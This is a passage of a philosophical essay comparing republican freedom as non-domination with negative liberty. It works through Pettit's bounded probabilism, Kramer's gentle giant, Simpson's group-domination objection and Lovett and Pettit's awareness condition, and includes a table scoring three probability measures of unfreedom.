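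Goldwater then argues that an enforced law, like a wall, interferes as soon as it is in place. Goodin and Jackson took actual interference with the white house to begin when the constable knocked. For Goldwater, it began when the city passed its ordinance, provided that the city enforces it. A slave lives under many such laws. They may forbid him to get an education, denounce slavery in public or hide his children from an auction. His master's permission doesn't make him free to do these things, just as a Mafia boss's permission doesn't make someone free to commit murder.

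Goldwater also doubts that even the kindest master could leave a slave entirely alone. If the slave wants to stop being a slave, the master must either let him go, in which case he is no longer a slave, or refuse, which is interference. Goldwater suspects that anyone who imagines a slave free from all interference is also imagining one who never asks for anything the master would refuse. Such a slave has adapted his desires to his situation, and both sides agree that this doesn't make a person free. Goldwater says much the same about Nora in Ibsen's *A Doll's House*, Pettit's example of a wife whose husband denies her nothing. Her husband indulges her only within what is acceptable for a banker's wife, and the marriage laws interfere with her throughout.

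If this is right, the slave's unfreedom doesn't depend on probabilities. Slavery makes people unfree by its nature, as Pettit says, but it does so by interfering with them. We certainly have good reason to be suspicious of the kind master as an example, because legal slavery involves many restrictions that no individual master can lift, and some of our conviction that his slave is unfree probably comes from those.

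Other defenders of negative freedom would reject the comparison between laws and walls, because a law against theft doesn't stop anyone from stealing in the way that a wall keeps a prisoner in. Moen notes that if laws took away the freedom to break them, there would be no criminals. On the pure negative view, an enforced law removes only the freedom to both break it and escape the penalty. Goldwater treats it as a truism that people are unfree to do what is illegal. Many would agree, but he then needs a broader notion of interference than Carter and Kramer's.

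His remarks about laws that nobody enforces raise a more serious difficulty. He compares these laws to walls with a hole in them, which don't confine a prisoner who can get through. He adds that a prisoner surrounded by guards who chose to let him go would be as free as one in a cell that wasn't escape-proof. Now suppose that the authorities return runaway slaves only when the owner asks, and that this owner never would. By the same reasoning, the slave should count as free to leave. Yet he is still legally a slave, and his owner could ask for him back at any time.

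Goldwater answers that Pettit has the same problem, because he too must decide whether people are unfree under a law that exists only on paper. But Pettit can distinguish a law that nobody can enforce from one that a particular man, such as the runaway's owner, can invoke whenever he likes.

Slavery has a legal system behind it, but suppose instead that two people are shipwrecked on an island and one of them has the only gun. The island has no laws or officials, and no custom that the one with the gun should give orders. He has never used it to threaten his companion and would let her do whatever she wanted. Does his power interfere with her, as a wall would?

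In a long footnote on domination outside the law, Goldwater describes a wife who is her husband's legal equal and an employee whose boss makes requests she can't refuse. He replies that people disagree about whether these women are unfree, so a theory can't fail merely by giving the wrong answer. He adds that his account is compatible with either view. Someone who thinks the women are unfree can describe whatever keeps them dominated as an ongoing interference, while someone who thinks they are free, perhaps because they could leave without much harm, can say the obstacles are too weak to count.

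Because of this flexibility, the argument doesn't settle what to say about the island. A wall interferes with someone who never touches it because it would stop her if she tried to get past. The man with the gun wouldn't stop his companion from doing anything, so he is more like the guards who let their prisoner walk out. Goldwater could still call the man's power an interference because the man could change his mind and use it. But Pettit says that the man dominates her for that same reason, so calling his power interference would not give a defender of negative freedom an independent explanation of why she is unfree. If Goldwater instead says that there is no interference, his theory implies that she is as free as she would be if the gun had gone down with the ship. A critic of republicanism who thinks that the gun still makes her less free has to go back to explaining this by the chance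 that the man will use it.

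## How do the rival measures score a power almost never used?

A critic who explains the island case by the chance that the man will use his gun must specify which chance. It might be the chance that he will use it, given what his companion is likely to do, or the chance that he would use it if she did various things, however unlikely she is to do them. It might also be the chance that he would use it if he turned against her. For a man who has never threatened anyone, the first two may be close to zero while the third is close to one.

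Pettit compared measures of these three kinds in *Freedom and Probability*, his 2008 reply to Goodin and Jackson. He calls his own position bounded probabilism. It treats some probabilities as relevant to freedom, such as how likely a court is to do its job, but leaves out how likely a person is to choose each option and how likely anyone with power over that person is to bear them ill will.

### Three measures

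Suppose A can choose between two options, x and y, and B can block either. P(x) is the probability that A chooses x, and P(block | x) is the probability that B blocks A if A tries to do x.

On the simple probability view, what matters is how probable it is that B will block A at all. To calculate this, we weight the chance of blocking for each option by the chance that A will choose it, and add the results:

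P(x) × P(block | x) + P(y) × P(block | y)

The liberal measure drops the weights. It is the sum of the chances that B would block each option if A tried it:

P(block | x) + P(block | y)

Kramer (2010), in *Freedom and the Rule of Law*, also makes the weights irrelevant, since his definition of unfreedom covers things a person never tries to do. Moen thinks republicans have caused confusion by writing as if their opponents counted only the hindrances that actually occur.

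The republican measure also covers the cases in which B's goodwill lapses. Republicans want it to be improbable that B will block either option, whatever B's attitude to A. Since B is presumably at least as likely to block an option when hostile as when friendly, it is enough to add up the chances for a hostile B:

P(block | x, B hostile) + P(block | y, B hostile)

On all three measures, a higher score means less freedom. The liberal and republican scores are sums of probabilities, so with two options they can be as high as 2. They are useful only for comparing positions in the same choice. If A gained a third option that B might occasionally block, these scores would go up, though A would hardly have become less free.

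### Scoring one choice

Let A be a slave with one free day a week, and B his master. A stays at home (x) on nine free days out of ten and visits his brother in another town (y) on the tenth. B never minds A staying at home, but half the time he would forbid the visit. If B turned against A, he would block both options, forbidding every visit and sending A out to the fields whenever A tried to stay at home.

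The simple measure is then 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. The liberal measure is 0 + 0.5 = 0.5. The republican measure is 1 + 1 = 2.

This position could change in any one of three ways. In the first, the slave loses interest in his brother and always stays at home. In the second, he charms his master, who would now forbid the visit only one time in a thousand. In the third, the master is unchanged, but a magistrate begins to hear slaves' complaints and stops 98 of every 100 attempts to interfere with them, whatever mood their masters are in.

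| | Simple | Liberal | Republican |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting position | 0.05 | 0.5 | 2 |
| The slave always stays at home | 0 | 0.5 | 2 |
| The slave charms his master | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 2 |
| A magistrate protects the slave | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

When the slave gives up visiting his brother, the simple measure falls to zero, as though he had become free by wanting less. The contented prisoner raises the same problem. Critics of republicanism can avoid it by using the liberal measure, which stays at 0.5.

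On the liberal measure, charming the master helps the slave ten times as much as getting the magistrate. On the republican measure, charming him does not help at all, while the magistrate removes 98 per cent of the problem.

Carter and Kramer would deny that the charm achieves so much, because they count combinations of acts. So the case of the charmed master doesn't really distinguish their view from Pettit's. We need a case in which a powerful person's restraint requires nothing of other people.

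The magistrate's protection leaves a republican score of 0.04, and Pettit does not insist on zero. According to Moen, Pettit thinks it would be "utterly irrational" to demand protection that could never fail. If the law generally works and an offender occasionally escapes punishment, Pettit calls this "a contingent occurrence, not an event that reveals a systematic vulnerability". He doesn't think anyone can say in general how reliable the law has to be. He compares this to the theory of knowledge, where it is similarly vague how easily a true belief could have been false and still count as knowledge.

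The magistrate lowers the score by reversing the master's orders. Most laws, as Pettit accepts, instead protect people by penalizing interference, and a penalty deters only those who want to avoid it. If the master were so hostile that he would gladly go to prison, a law that punished him afterwards would leave the republican score at 2.

Republicans could limit the hostility by varying only how the master feels about the slave, not how much he cares about his own money and safety. That restriction is reasonable, but it holds part of the master's will fixed, when the measure was meant to protect the slave whatever the master wanted. Alternatively, they could count the slave as undominated if the master cannot interfere with impunity, however little he minds the penalty. But then, as Moen points out, someone who interferes and is appropriately punished has not made the victim unfree in the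 republican sense. The victim of a fanatic could be undominated and still almost certain to suffer interference.

### The gentle giant

Kramer's 2003 book *The Quality of Freedom* describes a village that includes a giant who could easily make himself its tyrant. In Moen's retelling, the giant prefers to live in a secluded cave and loathes the idea of dealing with other people, let alone interfering with them. Kramer puts the probability that he will interfere at "effectively zero". The villagers know what the giant could do to them, but they also know how unlikely he is to do it, and they leave him alone and go about their lives without fear.

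The giant's restraint comes from distaste rather than goodwill, but the villagers don't have to earn it. They don't have to flatter him, and he would hate it if they tried. It is best to suppose that he would only hide if they came to his cave, since otherwise their safety might depend on keeping away. The example doesn't require a giant. Kramer notes that such power could come from a person's lineage or talents, if many people would eagerly serve him as soon as he let them.

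For any choice a villager faces, the simple and liberal scores are practically zero. Counting combinations of acts makes no difference, because the giant demands nothing in return for his restraint. But a hostile giant could block whatever he liked, so the republican score for a choice between two options is 2, the same as for the slave.

The two sides do disagree about this case. Kramer accepts that the giant is a dominator by Pettit's criteria, but denies that he significantly reduces anyone's overall freedom. He grants that such situations are rare but insists they are possible. When they occur, he says, the powerful person doesn't make others adjust their behaviour to suit him, and describing him as severely curtailing their freedom is "distortive rather than illuminating".

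Skinner replies that if the giant could interfere at will and with impunity, "the community is wholly enslaved". Pettit answers more generally, by imagining himself as the more powerful party. He may wish not to dominate, he says, but "whether I like it or not you are dependent and I exercise domination". He had already argued in *Republicanism* that one person can dominate another without being any more likely to interfere with her than she is with him. A village boy who steals apples from outside the cave interferes with the giant more than the giant will ever interfere with him. On Pettit's view the giant still dominates the boy, because he could do what he liked to the boy and nobody could stop him.

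Moen doubts that Pettit can consistently say this. The villagers have no good reason to fear the giant or defer to him, so they seem to pass the eyeball test. If they did have to be careful around him, they would lose some combinations of acts, which would reduce their freedom on the negative theory too. Moen adds that institutions to protect the village from the giant would restrict both him and the villagers who had to run them, without making interference any less probable. The villagers could reasonably object, so the institutions would not serve their common interests, and imposing them would be uncontrolled interference on Pettit's own account of legitimate government.

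This is a good argument against setting up the institutions, at least if the villagers don't want them. It does not settle whether the villagers are free without them, because people can lack something that isn't worth the trouble of getting. A republican could say that the villagers are somewhat unfree and are right to put up with it, but this is hard to reconcile with Skinner's description of them as wholly enslaved. We would expect someone to accept one evening a month of guard duty if it released them from slavery.

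One problem with the republican measure is that it gives the villagers the same score as a slave whose hostile master blocks everything he tries to do. Nobody thinks they are equally badly off, including Pettit, who accepts that domination is less intense when interference is less probable. But the measure leaves out probability, so he needs a second number to account for it.

An example from the political theorist Keith Dowding, which Moen discusses, also suggests that one number isn't enough. Two societies have the same constitution, regulatory institutions and enforcement. In one, women continually have to go to court to get their liberties respected, and in the other they rarely do. A republican measure that considers only how well the courts would protect a woman from a hostile man gives both societies the same score. Yet the women in the second society seem freer, because they can do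 what they want without a lawsuit. The example counts against versions of republicanism that consider only legal protection, but Pettit also considers social norms. Even so, it would be strange if it made no difference to these women how often men actually tried to interfere with them.

Perhaps the two measures describe different things. Boccacci (2023), in *Domination and Freedom*, argues that domination affects the quality of people's freedom rather than its quantity. On this view, Kramer could be right about how much freedom the villagers have, and republicans could still be right that there is something wrong with it. The view is attractive in the case of a slave who can go where he likes only while he keeps his master happy, since freedom on those terms is worth less to him. It is harder to see why the villagers' freedom is worth less to them. They can make long-term plans, speak their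 minds, and go years without having to think about the giant. If the only defect in their freedom is that the giant could end it, calling it a defect of quality doesn't help to explain why it matters.

### Why ignore the odds of ill will?

Republicans need a reason to suppose the giant will be hostile when we know he almost certainly won't be. They might appeal to caution, since the powerful can change their minds whenever they please and institutions usually last longer than moods. But if goodwill is fragile, it has a fair chance of lapsing, and the liberal measure can include that chance, though in the giant's case it is practically nil.

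Moen suggests that the more demanding versions of republicanism express greater risk aversion, like that of someone who gives up some of their wealth to protect the rest. This explains why a republican might want extensive security checks in public places even when an attack is improbable, while someone concerned with overall negative freedom would want them only if the threat was credible and severe enough. But even very cautious people will pay more to insure a house on a flood plain than a similar house on a hill, because a flood is more likely there. A republican who gives the giant's ill will the same weight however improbable it is therefore needs some reason other than caution.

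Pettit's own reason is that we treat one another as agents with open options. We count visiting his brother among the slave's options even if he rarely does it, because it is up to him whether he goes. Similarly, we count taking over the village among the giant's options, however unlikely he is to do it, because it is up to him whether he leaves his cave. Whether this would still be true if his motives could not change is a further question. Pettit's probabilism is bounded because we can use the probability that a court will work properly, which is not up to the giant, but not the probability that the giant will choose to take over.

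This view is partly right. Suppose a villager asks the giant to promise not to hurt her children, and he replies that there is hardly any chance he will. His answer is unsettling even if it is true, because she wanted him to decide not to hurt them, and he only predicted what he would do, as if it were not up to him.

But a promise wouldn't lower the republican score, because a hostile giant could break it. Even if treating the giant as an agent means wanting him to commit himself, it doesn't obviously mean disregarding his commitment when we measure the villagers' freedom. We also still treat people as agents when we rely on their good character. Someone who leaves a spare key with a neighbour knows that she could let herself in and read his letters, but he trusts her not to. It would be odd to tell him that he can respect her as an agent only by assessing his position as if she were hostile.

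Pettit could say that trust concerns what the neighbour will do, while freedom concerns what she could do. That is consistent, but it doesn't follow from her having open options. A critic can agree that she is able to read the letters and that the choice is hers, and still think the man's freedom depends on what she would do.

The comparison between the two agents' options also fails in an important respect, because the reason for dropping the slave's probabilities from the simple measure is not a reason for dropping the master's from the liberal one. We ignore how likely the slave is to visit his brother because we want to know what would happen if he tried. Once we suppose that he tries, that likelihood no longer matters, but his master's attitude still does, because it helps determine what would happen next.

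Pettit admits that his treatment of other people's wills may be an anthropocentric bias. Suppose the village also lies below a dormant volcano that is exactly as likely to erupt as the giant is to come down from his cave, and that either event would destroy the villagers' way of life. Most people would not call the villagers unfree because of the volcano, and liberals can agree, since they too usually count only obstacles that other agents create. But a liberal will regard both dangers as negligible, whereas a republican will regard the volcano as negligible and the giant's power as a form of servitude. The republican's distinction might look arbitrary to an observer who was not used to seeing giants as choosers.

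A republican can reply that we could hardly give up the habit, because we would have to stop arguing with people, making agreements with them and blaming them when they break their word. This is a good reason to keep thinking of the giant as someone who chooses to leave the village alone. But a villager can think of him that way, and even be grateful to him, while believing that she is just as free as her cousin in the next valley, where there are no giants.

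## Does the republican test make everyone dominated?

The cousin in the next valley has no giant above her village, but she does have neighbours. None of them could take over her life alone, but a dozen together could do most of what a giant could, though they have never considered it. If a power to interfere is enough for domination, however unlikely anyone is to use it, then her neighbours seem to dominate her, and everyone else who lives among other people seems to be dominated too.

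Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, argues that republicans can't avoid the conclusion that everyone is dominated, so nobody can ever have the freedom they describe. He imagines a slave with three masters. No master is strong enough to interfere with him alone, but any two could together. One master is eager to interfere, and the other two are too kind to help her. The slave is at the mercy of the kind masters, because he would suffer if either had a change of heart.

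Now suppose that all three are kind. The slave would be in danger only if two of them turned against him, but he still has reason to stay in their favor, and he is safe only because of what they happen to want. Simpson concludes that they dominate him together, although none of them does so alone.

Simpson gives a more realistic version, set in an Indian village. A Dalit, a member of the castes once called "untouchable", is drawing water from a well that the upper castes also use. He is strong and carries a knife, so he could fight off a single attacker. But an angry Brahmin is looking for someone to join him in an attack, and the Dalit depends on the bystanders to refuse. In a later version of the case, everyone in the village has come to reject the caste system, and the Dalit draws his water without a thought of danger. Simpson says that only the villagers' moral convictions have changed.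 Republicans hold that a master's moral convictions can't make his slave free, so it is hard to see how the villagers' convictions could make the Dalit free.

### Why republicans need groups to have power

A republican might reply that only an agent with a will of its own can dominate anyone, and that three people who have never discussed interfering with the slave are not such an agent. Simpson answers that Pettit's own theory relies on the power of people who are no more organised than this. In that theory, the state protects citizens from one another, and the people stop the state from dominating them by being ready to vote, protest and, in the last resort, revolt. But the people are not an organised body like a company, and no citizen can carry out a revolution alone. Their power is like that of holidaymakers on a beach, who are able to rescue a swimmer by forming a human chain even before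 anyone has joined hands.

Simpson therefore proposes a test for the power of a group. A group has power over someone if its members would succeed in interfering with them by all deciding to act together, while everyone else's will stayed the same. By this test, the people have power over the state, but the three kind masters also have power over the slave, and most of a country's citizens have power over any one citizen. If republicans accept the test, we all dominate one another, and even kings and generals are dominated, since other people could combine against them. If republicans reject it, the people have no power over the state, and the state dominates everyone.

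Simpson thinks republicans should give up the claim that only an external check on other people's power can make someone free, rather than conclude that we are all slaves. No institution can protect a person from every group that might form, so freedom has to depend partly on other people's virtue. He points out that older republicans gave civic virtue a central place, whereas Pettit can treat it only as a useful support for institutions.

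Niko Kolodny, whose own theory is about social hierarchy, made a similar objection in his 2023 book *The Pecking Order*. Icardi (2025), in *Relations of Inferiority and Structural Domination*, sets out the two republican premises that Kolodny combines. The first, which Kolodny calls possibilism, is that you are dominated if another will *can* encroach on you, even if you know that it won't. The second is that any will can dominate you, including a collective's. Kolodny then asks whether you would be encroached on if every other will, including corporate ones, willed it. The answer seems to be yes for everyone, which would mean that everyone is dominated.

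Republicans can't easily give up either premise. They need possibilism to say that a kind master dominates his slave, and they need collective wills to say that a state or a company can dominate people. Their best hope is to deny that a group already has every power its members would have if they got together.

### Strangers in the park

Lovett and Pettit (2019), in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, agree with Simpson that self-restraint, however virtuous, does not remove domination. They then describe a woman who jogs in a park every evening. Together, any two people who live nearby could attack her successfully, though neither could do it alone. Suppose that two of them would like to, but have never met. Lovett and Pettit say that these two, however, can't yet attack her as a pair, because each would have to know what the other wanted, and know that the other knew it too. They would also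 need an obvious plan, such as a place to lie in wait. In a healthy society, even asking around for an accomplice would be risky.

Lovett and Pettit call a group "capable" if its members would meet these conditions as soon as they wanted to interfere. A group whose members would not is only a "potential" team and dominates nobody. If the two strangers find each other and make a plan, they become a gang, and the jogger needs the law to protect her from them.

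This gives Lovett and Pettit an answer about the people and the state. In a well-functioning democracy, everyone knows that people who protest against an abusive government can expect support, and civic groups are ready to organise it. Someone who tried to raise a mob against a randomly chosen citizen could expect to be condemned. So the people may be able to resist the government but unable to gang up on an individual. Similarly, a lifeboat crew can launch a rescue at a minute's notice but could not rob a bank that quickly, even if the robbery took less strength. I would add that the answer depends on what citizens are disposed to support, which matters below.

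The three masters are harder to deal with, because they presumably know one another. Lovett and Pettit say that Simpson does not specify whether the masters meet the conditions. If they do, they dominate the slave. If they don't but easily could, he has good reason to fear that they will probably become able to interfere, but he is not yet dominated. Lovett and Pettit add that he can fail the eyeball test, because he can't look his masters in the eye without reason for fear, and still not be dominated. In their view, the test is for judging whether someone has enough protection against a power that we already know exists. Failing it doesn't prove that the power exists, much as spots don't prove that a child has measles.

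### A power that someone has, and one that someone might get

Pettit restated this reply in 2026 by distinguishing two kinds of possibility. It may be possible *for* an existing agent to interfere with you, as it is for the kind master, or possible *that* an agent with this power will come to exist, as when strangers might form a gang. Only an agent that already exists dominates you.

His example is a café whose customers are hostile racists. Suppose each of them knows the others would back him up if he taunted you or told you to get out. They then dominate you as a group, even if none of them does anything to you. But if each would willingly join in and none of them knows that the others would too, they do not dominate you, because Pettit's requirement that dominators know about their power also applies to groups.

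In both cafés, the customers might throw you out, and you have reason to worry about how likely that is. But Pettit's other ground for concern, that an actual agent has power over you, applies only in the café where the customers know they can rely on one another. He also uses this point to answer Kolodny's complaint that republicans worry about what happens in "some counterfactual world". We may describe a power by what its holder would do in other circumstances, but the holder has that power in the actual world.

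Pettit is right that the power exists even if it is never used, but this does not show that it matters apart from its possible use. A crack in a bridge also exists even if the bridge never falls. Engineers worry about the crack because the bridge might fall, and if they were certain it would hold, they could leave the crack alone. A critic can likewise argue that power matters only because it might be used.

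It would be unpleasant to sit in the café among people who shared an understanding that they could throw you out, even if you were sure they wouldn't. This seems to support Pettit, but these people also despise you, which is objectionable whether or not they can act on it. To find out whether their power is objectionable in itself, we need a group with the same power and no contempt.

### Does the awareness condition solve the problem?

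Five friends are spending a week in a remote cabin. Any four of them could overpower the fifth. If four of them wanted to, they would soon find out that the others did too, and they would hardly need a plan. The four seem to be a capable team by Lovett and Pettit's definition, since all that stops them is that they don't want to do it. The same may be true of the reformed villagers at the well, if they talk to one another as much as villagers usually do.

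The law gives the fifth friend some protection, because the police could arrest the others afterwards. But police officers also know one another, train together and have plans for using force. Republicans can say that judges, journalists and voters keep the police in check. In many countries they do, but they too might combine, and they protect the fifth friend only if they are willing to act.

Pettit's description of the café suggests a narrower account, on which a group has the power to interfere only if its members, as they now are, could count on one another's support. The four friends would then not dominate the fifth, because anyone who proposed attacking him would get no help. This account fits what Lovett and Pettit say about democracy, where people can resist the government because they are already disposed to support others who resist.

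But on this account, the decency of the other four saves the fifth friend from domination. The decency of any three is an external check on the fourth, but the decency of all four is self-restraint when they are considered as a group, and republicans say self-restraint is not enough.

The result is stranger in the case of slavery. Suppose a kind master dies and leaves his slave to his three kind children, on terms that prevent any one of them from interfering without another's help. The children have no procedure for making joint decisions, and none of them could count on help if she wanted to mistreat the slave. On the narrower account, replacing one kind owner with three has ended the slave's domination in this respect, although nobody has freed him.

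Republicans could avoid this by returning to the broader account, on which the children dominate him because they would soon coordinate if they wanted to. But on that account the friends in the cabin dominate too. Alternatively, republicans could say that it matters whether someone is subject to a single will. The slave of one master knows whom he depends on and can plead with him, whereas there may be no particular person for the Dalit to plead with. This is a real difference, but Simpson doubts that it could make one of them free and the other unfree, since a group's interference may be at least as bad as an individual's.

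Kolodny raises two further objections to the awareness condition, and Pettit answers both in a footnote. Kolodny says a group's ignorance of its own strength is hardly an external constraint on it. Pettit considers this irrelevant because, on his view, a group unaware of its strength has no power that needs constraining. Kolodny also says the group will probably discover its strength. Pettit treats this like the case of the master in Spain who has forgotten his slave, where he thinks domination is likely but has not begun.

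That is consistent, but it means that a customer's freedom can depend on a single remark. In the café where each racist thinks he is the only one, nobody dominates her until one of them mutters something and the others nod, though she was hardly safe a moment earlier. Pettit can say that she had good reason to fear what was about to happen, but that is a concern about probability, which critics of republicanism can share.

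The condition also makes him treat two kinds of unlikely event very differently. He disregards how unlikely a gentle giant is to become hostile, but considers how unlikely strangers are to discover that they have a common purpose. This follows from his bounded probabilism. Carter and Shnayderman report Kramer's objection that whether anyone will acquire power over us is always a matter of greater or lesser probability.

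The awareness condition answers the charge that random strangers dominate us. It mostly leaves the charge unresolved for people who know one another, because we then have to decide how easily they must be able to combine before their power counts as actual. Lovett and Pettit say governments can make it harder for hostile groups to form, and they agree with Simpson that it is a triumph when governments succeed. According to Moen (2024), in *Freedom and its unavoidable trade-off*, Simpson also argued in 2019 that the social norms behind such institutions can change, so people still depend on one another's wills.

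Another republican, Dorothea Gädeke, avoids the problem by holding that only robust power dominates. In an example that Icardi discusses, an armed mugger could attack anyone in a park. Gädeke calls his power opportunistic if he can attack only because he has caught someone alone, and others would stop him as soon as they turned up. His power is robust if he is a man attacking a woman in a society whose sexist norms give men power over women. On this view, neighbours do not dominate anyone merely because they could gang up on one another.

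But it also seems to follow that the castaway with the only gun does not dominate his companion, since the island has no society to give him a superior position. Lovett and Pettit disagree with Gädeke here and say that an armed mugger dominates anyone he finds alone at night. Kolodny (2025), in *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation*, replies that Gädeke's theory escapes his objections because it is really a theory of social hierarchy.

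### The general with the missiles

Distinguishing actual from potential agents does not help republicans with an individual who already has a terrible weapon and knows it. In a case Gerald Gaus described in 2003, a former Soviet general in Ukraine kept a battery of nuclear missiles in working order throughout the 1990s, as a hobby. Gaus had never heard of the general, who never did anything to him. Gaus accepts that he was a little less secure than he thought, but he finds it counterintuitive to say that he became freer when the general gave up the missiles.

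Some republicans, including Lovett in earlier work, reply that domination requires a social relationship in which people have to take account of one another when deciding what to do. Gaus never had to take account of the general. Bryan (2021) rejects this reply in *Freedom as non-domination, robustness, and distant threats*, arguing that someone can dominate people by manipulating their options without their knowledge, so watching the powerful closely is a common symptom of being dominated rather than part of what domination is. Pettit's example of a worker who learns only later what her contract allowed supports Bryan on this point.

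Bryan therefore accepts that the general dominates everyone within range. He thinks this sounds absurd only if we treat it as a final verdict on how free each person is. He would rather use it to test institutions. If one man can keep nuclear missiles as a hobby, then somebody has failed to regulate weapons, enforce the law or keep track of old stockpiles. Countries with good missile defences may be protected from him while others are not. Republicans can respond by calling for international cooperation and better monitoring, which many of them already want.

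He is surely right that the general's missiles reveal a defect in institutions. But people who care only about probability would also want to take them away, because even a small chance of a nuclear attack is worth a lot of trouble to avoid. Probability would also help them decide whom to disarm first. Suppose inspectors discover two such generals and can disarm only one this year. One is a contented hobbyist, and the other drinks heavily and writes angry letters to foreign governments. The inspectors would obviously disarm the second, but a test based only on unchecked power gives them no reason to choose him, because both generals have the same unchecked power.

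A defect in institutions is also different from a loss of freedom. A hospital with no backup generator has a serious defect even if the power never fails, but we would not normally say that its patients had been getting worse treatment all along. If Gaus learned years later about the missiles, he would probably say that he had been in danger. Republicans need a reason to add that he had been unfree, and the fact that better regulation would have protected him is not one.

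The political theorist Paul Sagar objects that OPEC, the oil producers' organisation, could sharply raise its prices at any time, yet this mere possibility does not plausibly make everyone in the world unfree. Bryan accepts that it does, and concludes that the world economy needs radical reform. But he counts only threats that come from intentional action rather than, say, an earthquake, that affect people's standing as citizens, and that could be carried out without a drastic change in human psychology or society.

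Bryan also admits that protecting people from all these threats might conflict with republican aims, a problem he leaves open. Worldwide rules strict enough to do this would leave citizens with fewer decisions to make through their own democracies. Republicans think a state dominates its citizens unless they control it, and rules that guard against distant generals could weaken citizens' control over the governments that enforce those rules.

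### Protection is also interference

The drawbacks of protection raise a more general difficulty, which Moen describes as a trade-off between two dimensions of freedom, scope and robustness. Scope is how many kinds of interference by other people a theory counts as making someone unfree. Robustness is how far the theory requires people to be safe from that interference whatever others might want. Moen measures robustness by "socially possible worlds", each of which is a different combination of everyone's preferences. Minimal robustness requires only that nobody interferes under the actual combination, while maximal robustness requires that nobody would interfere under any combination.

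Suppose Ruth walks along a lane to work, and her neighbour Sam could block it with his cart. If Sam doesn't want to, Ruth can walk to work and Sam can put his cart where he likes. To make sure Ruth could still get through if Sam did want to block the lane, somebody has to be ready to stop him, and that is interference with Sam. So a theory that counts every restriction as a loss of freedom can't require that Ruth be protected from Sam and still say that both are free. It has to ignore some restrictions or demand less protection.

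Pure negative freedom has maximal scope and minimal robustness. On this view, Ulysses is unfree to steer his ship when his crew tie him to the mast, even though he ordered them to. Republicans reduce the scope by not counting interference that the person controls, so they can demand more robustness. But Moen points out that no theory can demand maximal robustness, however little interference it counts, because there will always be some combination of preferences under which somebody would stop you.

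Christian List and Laura Valentini tried in 2016 to combine the wide scope of the negative theory with the robustness of the republican one. They thought a theory of freedom should pick out the constraints that need justifying and should fit the way people ordinarily talk. A prisoner is unfree even if a democratic state has convicted him fairly, and he can still ask for a justification, so they counted every constraint as a loss of freedom. The slave of a kind master is also unfree, so they included constraints that the master could impose but doesn't. They called the result "freedom as independence". On this view, you are free to do something only if nobody stops you and nobody has the power to.

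List and Valentini say that a slave is unfree to take a nap if his master could stop him, however unlikely the master is to do it. Carter and Shnayderman reply that on this view nobody is free to do anything. In their example, a man called Mark wants to take a nap, and his wife could easily stab him with a kitchen knife once he fell asleep, though she has no wish to. List and Valentini's view makes Mark just as unfree to nap as the slave. It also makes him as unfree to nap as a man whose wife is about to stab him, since he already lacks that freedom entirely.

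List and Valentini say that only "nearby" possible worlds count, and that independence could come in degrees. Neither qualification helps much in Mark's case. His wife only has to pick up the knife, so the world in which she stabs him is very close to the actual one, even though it is improbable. Making that world less accessible would mean restricting what she can do, perhaps by locking up the knives, which would count as taking away her freedom.

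Perhaps List and Valentini could count only interference that the law permits, which would distinguish the master from Mark's wife. Carter and Shnayderman answer that this would abandon List and Valentini's own starting point, because it makes sense to ask for a justification of dangers that the law forbids. Pedestrians can reasonably ask why a crossing has no barriers to protect them from cars, even if the answer is that accidents are rare and barriers are expensive. The law also permits a great deal of ordinary interference. Mark's wife may get into the bathroom before him, and his neighbour may mow the lawn while he is trying to sleep.

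Carter and Shnayderman also think considering only whether interference is possible hides differences that matter. List and Valentini had used the US Patriot Act, which expanded the government's security powers, to support their view. Joe is a white, middle-class Christian who works for an insurance company in South Dakota, and Musa is a young Muslim from Pakistan who is studying nuclear physics in the United States. On freedom as independence, the act affects their freedom equally. On the negative view, it makes Musa much less free than Joe, because officials are much more likely to use their powers on him.

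Republicans have a better answer about the kitchen knife. Mark's wife could not stab him with impunity, so on Pettit's account her ability to do it does not make him unfree. According to Moen, this narrows the scope of republican freedom further, so that it requires only moderate protection and people may be able to have it. But he finds the requirement too vague to settle whether they can, since Pettit does not say exactly how reliable the law has to be.

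The appeal to impunity is also more convincing for one person with a knife than for a large group. Carter and Shnayderman point out that there is always a possibility that some group could get the means to take over the state, and its members would then have little reason to fear punishment by the state. Republicans can't answer this by adding more police, since the police might join in. They have to rely on a takeover being hard to organise and on enough people being unwilling to help.

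## Does a party that could never want to interfere have the power to?

Unwillingness can vary in strength, as with three hypothetical masters who have never beaten their slaves. The first is placid. He has never felt like beating anyone, and on any given day there is only a tiny chance that he will. The second is principled. He decided forty years ago that beating people is wrong and has not wavered since. The third is so horrified by the idea that he can't bring himself to do it. When a neighbour once put a stick in his hand and urged him on, he dropped it. We might say that each will reliably never beat his slave.

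On the probability view, these masters differ only in how likely they are to interfere, and a placid enough man could be as safe to live with as a horrified one. Republicans object to the power to interfere rather than the chance of interference, and it isn't obvious that the horrified master has that power. He has the stick, the strength and the legal right. But if having a power also requires being able to choose to use it, he lacks the power that the other two have.

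### Why goodwill isn't enough

Pettit holds that a power to interfere stops being dominating only when something outside the holder's will controls it. Simpson calls this the Externally Controlled Will Requirement, and the case of the alcohol cupboard illustrates it. Suppose Bob keeps the key from Andrea until the next day, as she instructed, but only because she irritates him or because he has decided that drink is bad for her. Her evening is the same, but Bob now dominates her because he is acting on his own wishes, which happen to match her instructions.

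Moral convictions don't meet the requirement either. In a 2012 passage quoted by Simpson, Pettit says that someone who thinks it wrong to interfere may still come to prefer interfering, through weakness of will, malice or "a will for evil". The principled master has a firm conviction, but he can still choose whether to act on it tomorrow. According to Simpson, Pettit also holds that people in Kant's kingdom of ends, an imaginary community whose members all respect one another, would still dominate one another if they had no state. Republicans can't easily relax the requirement, because if an internal check were enough, the slave of a kind master would be free.

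But according to Simpson, Pettit allowed in 2008 that the check may be internal if it disables the holder, as a phobia does. A master too terrified of water to row to the island where his slave lives presumably counts as unable to interfere there, rather than merely disinclined to. So a restraint counts if it closes off interference to the holder, whether it is internal or external. Pettit says that external checks work by removing the option of interfering, replacing it, or putting it "cognitively off the menu", and horror can do the last of these at least as well as a policeman can.

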